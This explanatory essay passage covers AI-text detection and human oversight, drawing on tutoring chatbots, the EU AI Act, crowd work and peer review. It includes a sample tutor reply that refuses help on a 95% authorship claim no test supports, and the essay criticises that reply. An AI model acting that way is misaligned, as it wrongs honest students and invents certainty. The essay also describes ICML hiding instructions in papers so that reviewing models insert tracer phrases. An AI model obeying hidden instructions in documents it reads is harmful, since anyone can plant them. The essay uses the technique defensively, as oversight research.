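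How strict the check is should depend on how easily someone can correct a mistake. If the tutor misses a borrowed essay, the teacher will still read it and the student will still face exams. A prize or a university place is harder to take back, which is a reason to ask for drafts before announcing the result. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that, after clearing Kundizeza, the prize introduced AI declarations for shortlisted writers and for publishers submitting stories. Declarations tell honest writers what they have to disclose, though they won't stop a determined liar.

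### What institutions and companies advise

Most advice to institutions is to treat a detector's result as a reason to look further. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns against accusing a writer based on a detector alone. The Commonwealth Foundation agrees, although it considers detectors useful indicators. Steptoe, a law firm that advises universities, emphasizes the due-process side of the Adelphi ruling.

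The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, advises that the university should carry the burden of proof in disciplinary cases, so students shouldn't have to prove that they wrote their own essays. In 2025, Australia's higher-education regulator told universities that AI use is almost impossible to detect with certainty and urged them to redesign their assessments.

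OpenAI told teachers in 2023 that detectors did not work reliably and that ChatGPT could not determine whether it had written a text. ChatGPT still can't do this, but the best detectors now work reliably on ordinary AI text.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, counts assuming bad intent on thin evidence as overcaution, along with lecturing people who didn't ask for it. By default, Claude should treat a user like a relatively trusted adult member of the public. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would work best across all of them.

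In the tutoring example, that means considering every student who chats casually and then pastes in a tidy essay. About 15% of these students had borrowed the essay in the earlier calculation, which used invented figures. A reply that treats them all as cheats would wrong the other 85%.

The constitution also asks Claude to be honest and avoid hidden agendas, which limits how tactful a chatbot can be. If a student asks directly whether the essay sounds like AI, the tutor should give its impression and explain how little it proves, rather than pretend to have no opinion.

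### What the tutoring chatbot can do

The tutor has at least five options when the essay arrives.

| Response | If the student wrote the essay | If the student didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Review it and say nothing about authorship | Gets the help they asked for | May hand it in without understanding it |
| Ask a neutral question about the argument | Practises explaining it | Has to work out the argument or reveals a gap |
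| Give hints instead of finished edits | Gets slower help, but may learn more | Has to do some of the thinking |
| State a doubt and its limits | May feel accused | May admit to having had help |
| Report it to the teacher | May face an investigation | The teacher can look at other evidence |

Saying nothing is reasonable when authorship doesn't matter, for example if an adult wants a cover letter shortened. A tutor that says nothing misses an opportunity, because a question about the argument is useful to the student whether or not they wrote the essay. The tutor can ask it without deciding who wrote the essay, so a false suspicion does almost no harm.

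But the question has to be genuine. If the tutor presents it as ordinary feedback but secretly scores the answer as evidence of cheating, it is deceiving the student. The tutor should ask only what it would ask any student with the same essay, and should truthfully explain why if the student wants to know.

A tutor can fairly give hints instead of finished edits if the teacher has set it up that way for everyone, but not if it does so only for students whose writing seems suspicious. Those students would get slower help without knowing why, and if the suspicion depends on dialect or formality, the slower help would repeatedly go to the same groups.

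Stating a doubt about who wrote a draft makes sense when the student asks, or when authorship affects what the tutor is allowed to do. For example, a teacher may have told the tutor to give feedback only on students' own drafts. The tutor can then ask every student how they wrote their draft, without mentioning a suspicion or a percentage.

Reporting should depend on rules the school has set and explained to students in advance. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not, for now, report human misconduct to outside parties without authorization. Even with authorization, a report should contain observations the teacher can check, such as that the student couldn't explain the third paragraph. The line "probably AI" would look like evidence but add only the tutor's opinion, and the Adelphi case shows how far a case can proceed on such a finding before anyone questions it.

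### A poor reply and a better one

Suppose the student's essay argues that the Treaty of Versailles punished Germany without weakening it. The third paragraph claims that nobody stopped the German army in 1936 because German industry was intact. The student asks, "is this good enough to hand in?" A poor reply would be:

> This doesn't sound like you. Your other messages are short and mostly in lower case, but this essay has perfect spelling and two neat counter-arguments. I'm 95% sure an AI wrote it. I can't help with work that isn't yours, and you should tell your teacher before they find out.

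The assistant judges an essay by the standards of chat messages, and no test supports the 95% figure. It also overlooks the older sibling, refuses to help a student who may have done nothing wrong, and gives no feedback on the history.

A better reply would be:

> It's nearly there. Your thesis is clear, and you take the counter-arguments seriously. The weak spot is the third paragraph's claim that nobody stopped the German army in 1936 because Germany still had its industry. France and Britain could have responded but chose not to. Why do you think they held back? A rough answer is fine, and then we can fix the paragraph together. It's also worth checking your teacher's rules on outside help before you hand it in, because you may need to say if a person or an AI helped with the wording or the ideas.

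This reply answers the question and points out a real mistake. The feedback is useful to a student who wrote the essay, and it requires one who didn't to think about 1936. The reminder about outside help isn't an accusation as long as the tutor gives it to everyone about to submit an essay.

The student might then ask, "do you think i used ai?" The tutor could answer:

> I can't tell. The essay is more formal than your messages, but that's normal for an essay. I asked about 1936 because the paragraph has a gap, and your teacher may ask about it too.

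If the student replies that ChatGPT wrote most of the essay, the tutor no longer has to guess. It can explain that handing it in as the student's own work may break the rules, and offer to help the student write a new version, starting from their own answer about 1936.

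## Oversight that assumes a human did the work

A tutoring chatbot can often help a student without determining who wrote the essay. Some other systems depend on who did the writing, because they are meant to bring a person's own judgement or knowledge into a process.

| Safeguard | What the person should contribute | What the institution usually receives |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of an AI's decision | A check that can overrule the AI | An approval, perhaps with a reason |
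| Ratings used to train or test a model | A preference or a label | A click or a short comment |
| Peer review | An expert's assessment of a paper | A report and a score |
| Survey | An experience or opinion | Ticked boxes and written answers |
| Professional sign-off | A qualified person's view that the work is sound | A signature |
| Educational certificate | Knowledge and skill | Coursework and exam answers |

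In each case, the person could hand the task to a chatbot and pass on the result. For example, if people who rate a model's answers copy another model's choices, the developer trains on the other model's preferences instead of human ones.

### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and education. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that the overseers must be able to:

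- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

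The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, it now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and grading, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

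Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do. It gives no way to check that an overseer considered a case, and it doesn't mention overseers who ask a second AI what to decide. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticize a related gap, the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between AI providers and the organizations that use their systems. Awareness alone is also weak protection, since an overseer can understand automation bias and still approve every recommendation.

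### Delegation in paid tasks and surveys

Researchers often pay crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, to label data, rate models' answers or fill in surveys. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they had used a model to answer open-ended questions. The two figures don't establish a trend, because the 2025 figure counts only people who admitted using a model.

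Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. They may be better at spotting AI text, or they may have run more studies. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

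Nearly all of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions. Most of the 31 relied on warnings or attention checks, which are simple questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI-generated survey responses passed standard quality checks, so passing such checks is little evidence that a person answered.

### Delegation in peer review

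The best evidence on delegation comes from peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. For *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran Pangram, his company's detector, on reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and *Nature* reported the result. For *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a separate detector on reviews from 2021 and AI-written counterparts. Desai and colleagues ran Pangram on reviews that 47 journals had published online since late September 2026.

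*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied the machine-learning conference ICML, which put its 2026 reviewers under one of two policies. One banned language models completely. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the papers.

| Reviews | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Pangram | 21% fully AI-generated |
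| ICLR 2025, sample | Shen and Wang's detector | 20% AI-generated |
| *Nature Communications* 2025, sample | Shen and Wang's detector | 12% AI-generated |
| 47 journals, autumn 2026 | Pangram | 49% AI-generated (770 of 1,559) |
| ICML 2026, under the ban | Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using AI |
| ICML 2026, under the ban | Hidden text in the papers | About 1.5% of reviews caught |

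False positives can't explain much of this. Pangram labelled none of ICLR's 2022 reviews fully AI-generated, and Shen and Wang's detector flagged only 3 of about 4,500 reviews from 2022 and 2023. Polishing probably can't explain the journal figure either. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 3.1% of polished reviews. At that rate, it would have flagged about 48 of the 1,559 journal reviews even if a model had polished every one, although the rate may differ for the newer version that Desai and colleagues used. The 47 journals aren't a random sample of scientific journals, so 49% isn't an estimate for peer review as a whole.

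The two ICML figures aren't directly comparable because one counts reviewers and the other counts reviews. The survey respondents were also volunteers, and the organizers had excluded anyone they had already caught. But the gap is so large that the hidden text must have missed most of the AI use. When Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of reviews written under the ban, it labelled only about half of them human.

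### Delegation at work and in education

Evidence on professional sign-off is less direct. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 48,340 people in which about half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and over half had hidden their AI use and presented its output as their own. The study covered work in general, so it doesn't measure how often engineers or doctors sign AI-written documents they haven't checked.

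In November 2026, England's university regulator and the charity Advance HE published research based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, quotes its conclusion that students could often use AI "in ways that cannot be reliably detected". Goldbach sells software that records how people write, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but he didn't do the research. The research collected opinions and didn't measure how many students delegate their work to AI.

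### Why checking the text isn't enough

One response would be to run an AI-text detector on everything that overseers, reviewers and respondents send in. The argument against relying on this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The safeguard needs a person's independent judgement.
2. The institution sees mainly the text that the person submits.
3. AI wording doesn't prove that the person used no judgement, and human wording doesn't prove that they used any.
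4. Therefore, checking the text can't certify that oversight took place.

**Whether the safeguard needs human judgement** depends on its purpose. If a researcher only wants accurate labels, a model may do as well as a person. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. Human work can also be poor without AI. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) discarded the answers of 23 of its 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93.

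In an opinion survey, a model's answer isn't the respondent's opinion, however plausible it sounds. A second AI might be a useful check on an AI's decisions, but it may share the first one's mistakes. Some institutions also want human judgement for its own sake. ICML's *LLM Policy* lists keeping human assessment "a crucial part of the reviewing process" among its objectives.

ICML's experiment is limited evidence about how much the human part matters, because it compared two policies rather than reviews with and without AI. Kim and colleagues randomly moved some papers from the permissive policy to the ban. The acceptance rates were 26.5% under the permissive policy and 27.0% under the ban, and the average scores were almost identical. But many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, and many under the permissive policy wrote their own reviews, so the averages could hide a modest effect on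 the reviews that did change.

In most current systems, **institutions see mainly text**, but they could collect more. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-generated answers, 28 had relied partly on suspiciously fast completion times. Some ICML reviewers suggested that the conference provide its own chatbot and log how reviewers use it. Other systems give a detector no text to examine, as when an overseer clicks "approve" 200 times a day.

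The ICML survey provides good evidence that a review's wording is only weakly linked to whose judgement it contains. Among reviewers who had used AI, 73.8% had used it to edit or polish text they had written, and 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. These are self-reports, but many of those reviews probably contained AI wording and a person's own assessment. Under the permissive policy, 14.8% of reviewers admitted using AI to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the policy prohibited. Any of them who put the AI's answer in their own words would have produced a human-written review containing an AI's judgement. A detector for AI-generated ideas might catch some of these reviews, but it couldn't show whether the reviewer had checked the AI's criticism against the paper.

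Emi draws a stronger conclusion from AI wording. He found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and argues that reviewers must have delegated their judgement too, since polishing alone wouldn't change the score. That is possible, but reviewers who use AI may also be more generous or review different papers. ICML avoided those problems by using random assignment, and found no difference in scores.

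AI use can still be evidence that someone delegated the thinking, even if it doesn't prove it. ICML caught 51 reviewers using AI in more than half of their reviews. The essay *AI's latest casualty* argues that these reviewers had probably delegated the thinking too, because the method mainly caught people who gave a model the paper and used its output. This is a reasonable suspicion, although ICML did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

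So a text check can't certify oversight, but it can reveal some cases where oversight was probably missing. Suppose that 30 of 100 reviewers delegate their judgement, and a detector catches the 15 who submit the model's text unedited without flagging anyone else (invented figures). Of the 85 who pass, 15 delegated, so passing the check lowers the probability that a reviewer delegated from 30% to about 18%.

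### What detection is still good for

Catching unedited AI text is worthwhile even if other delegation goes unnoticed. ICML did it without a general AI-text detector. The organizers put instructions in each paper, where human readers wouldn't normally see them, for a model to include two phrases in its review. The phrases were picked at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. After people had checked every match, ICML identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

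Such checks may also deter people. Among reviewers whom ICML randomly assigned to a policy, Pangram labelled 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. So the ban changed behaviour, though far from completely. The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the threat of detection and how much from the rule itself, since many people follow rules that nobody enforces.

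Institutions can also use detectors to estimate how common AI text is without accusing anyone. A few false positives matter much less here, because the institution can correct the total for a known error rate. If a conference learns that a fifth of its reviews are AI-generated, it can give reviewers fewer papers, which many ICML respondents thought would help. However, the estimate wouldn't measure how many reviewers had stopped thinking about the papers themselves.

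Hidden text reduces trust. NeurIPS used it in 2026, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes computer scientist Sören Auer's complaint that it treats reviewers "as suspects". Auer had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. But Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of copied reviews.

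### Planted errors

A different approach is to test whether the oversight works by inserting known mistakes into the material and counting how many the reviewer finds. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used a simple version for labelling, testing annotators on four examples whose correct labels were clear from high agreement in an earlier round.

Careful people miss many planted errors. In a study of reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine, or about 30%. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives a similar figure for the same study, which involved 607 reviewers. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted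 flaw. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer delegated the work or didn't read the paper.

A high catch rate doesn't prove that a human did the work either. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. A reviewer who copied a good model's comments could easily pass a test like this. The results don't show that AI reviews better than people, because the papers and errors differed from those in the *BMJ* study.

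Three details matter when designing such a test:

- **What is missing.** No system found seven of Litvak's errors, and all seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A test that includes only visible mistakes would miss this weakness.
- **False alarms.** The best system made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, and Litvak didn't check how many of the others were right. A reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error.
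- **Several errors in one document.** An obvious mistake might distract from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that AI systems' catch rate was 4.9 percentage points lower when the worst of the other errors was blatant than when it was merely clear. The 95% confidence interval ran from 11.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher, so there may be no effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a school uses an AI to grade 960 essays, and a teacher has to confirm every grade (all figures are invented). The AI has graded 20 essays wrongly, but nobody knows this yet. The school adds 40 essays with grades it knows to be wrong, using old essays so that no current student gets a false grade. The teacher then checks all 1,000.

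The teacher catches 30 of the 40 planted errors, a catch rate of 75%. They also find 15 real errors, which a colleague confirms. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, the school can estimate how many there were:

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ catch rate = 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20

The teacher therefore missed about five. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 60% to 86%, so the teacher could have missed from two to ten.

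The table adds two other teachers. One approves every grade without looking. The other asks a chatbot about each essay and copies its answer.

| Teacher | Planted errors caught (of 40) | Real errors found (of 20) | Estimated misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each grade | 30 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | No estimate | 20 |
| Copies a chatbot | 28 | 5 | 2 | 15 |

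The test easily exposes a teacher who approves everything. A teacher who catches 75% of errors would miss all five planted errors only about 0.1% of the time, so five would be enough. But the test can't distinguish a teacher who checks each grade from one who copies a chatbot. The school would need to give each teacher more than 1,000 planted errors to reliably tell a 75% catch rate from a 70% one.

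The last row also shows a more serious problem. The chatbot is good at finding the errors the school planted, but it shares a weakness with the grading AI, perhaps that both overlook wrong facts in fluent essays. It therefore finds only a quarter of the real errors, and the school concludes that the chatbot missed two when it actually missed 15. The school could reduce this problem by planting mistakes the grading AI has made in the past. The test would then measure whether someone or something catches the AI's own errors.

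### Other safeguards that don't require proof of authorship

Planted errors are one of several ways to check or encourage real oversight without deciding who wrote a text.

| Safeguard | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How many known mistakes the reviewer catches | An AI may catch them too |
| Independent second reviewer | Whether two checks reach the same result | Both may rely on the same model |
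| Live task | What the person can do under supervision | Says little about earlier work |
| Recorded process | When and how the person worked | Doesn't capture attention, and intrudes on privacy |
| Responsibility for outcomes | Who answers for a mistake | Mistakes may surface late or never |

A second reviewer helps most when their mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. If another teacher in the example independently caught 75% of errors, the two together would miss only about one of the 20. If both copied the same chatbot, they would still miss 15. In Litvak's results, running the same model three times found no more errors, but pooling the general-purpose models from different companies raised the total from 71 to 91. Even different models share some weaknesses. Together, the 11 systems missed seven errors, though they would almost certainly have found every one if their misses had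 been independent. The EU's requirement that two people separately confirm a biometric match therefore loses much of its value if both consult the same AI.

Live tasks, such as supervised or oral exams, suit educational certificates because a certificate is meant to show what a person can do. They suit everyday oversight less well, since an overseer who does well in a supervised test may still approve everything the following week.

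Recording the process can cover everyday work. As with draft histories, the record is more useful if it captures the order of events. For example, the school could require teachers to enter their own grade before they see the AI's. This would prevent them from simply agreeing with the grading AI, but they could still ask another AI.

Holding people responsible for the outcome avoids monitoring how they work. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose any use of language models and holds them responsible for what the models write. ICML holds reviewers responsible for their whole review under both policies and can discipline them for made-up content. This approach works best when someone will eventually discover a mistake and can trace it to the person responsible, as when a structure fails and an engineer's signature is on the plans.

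It works less well for peer review. Emi cites the economist Alex Imas's argument that checking whether an AI review is any good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. Rating a review's quality takes less effort, but the ratings can reflect things other than quality. At ICML, the senior reviewers who oversaw each paper gave higher ratings to longer reviews. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were about 7% longer and rated slightly higher, and adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings.

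Opinion surveys are the hardest case because opinion questions have no correct answers. Researchers can't plant an error for respondents to catch or hold them responsible for a wrong answer. They also can't check one respondent's answer against another's, since two people can hold different opinions. If it matters that a person answered, researchers may have to interview people face to face, which costs more and may make some of them less candid.
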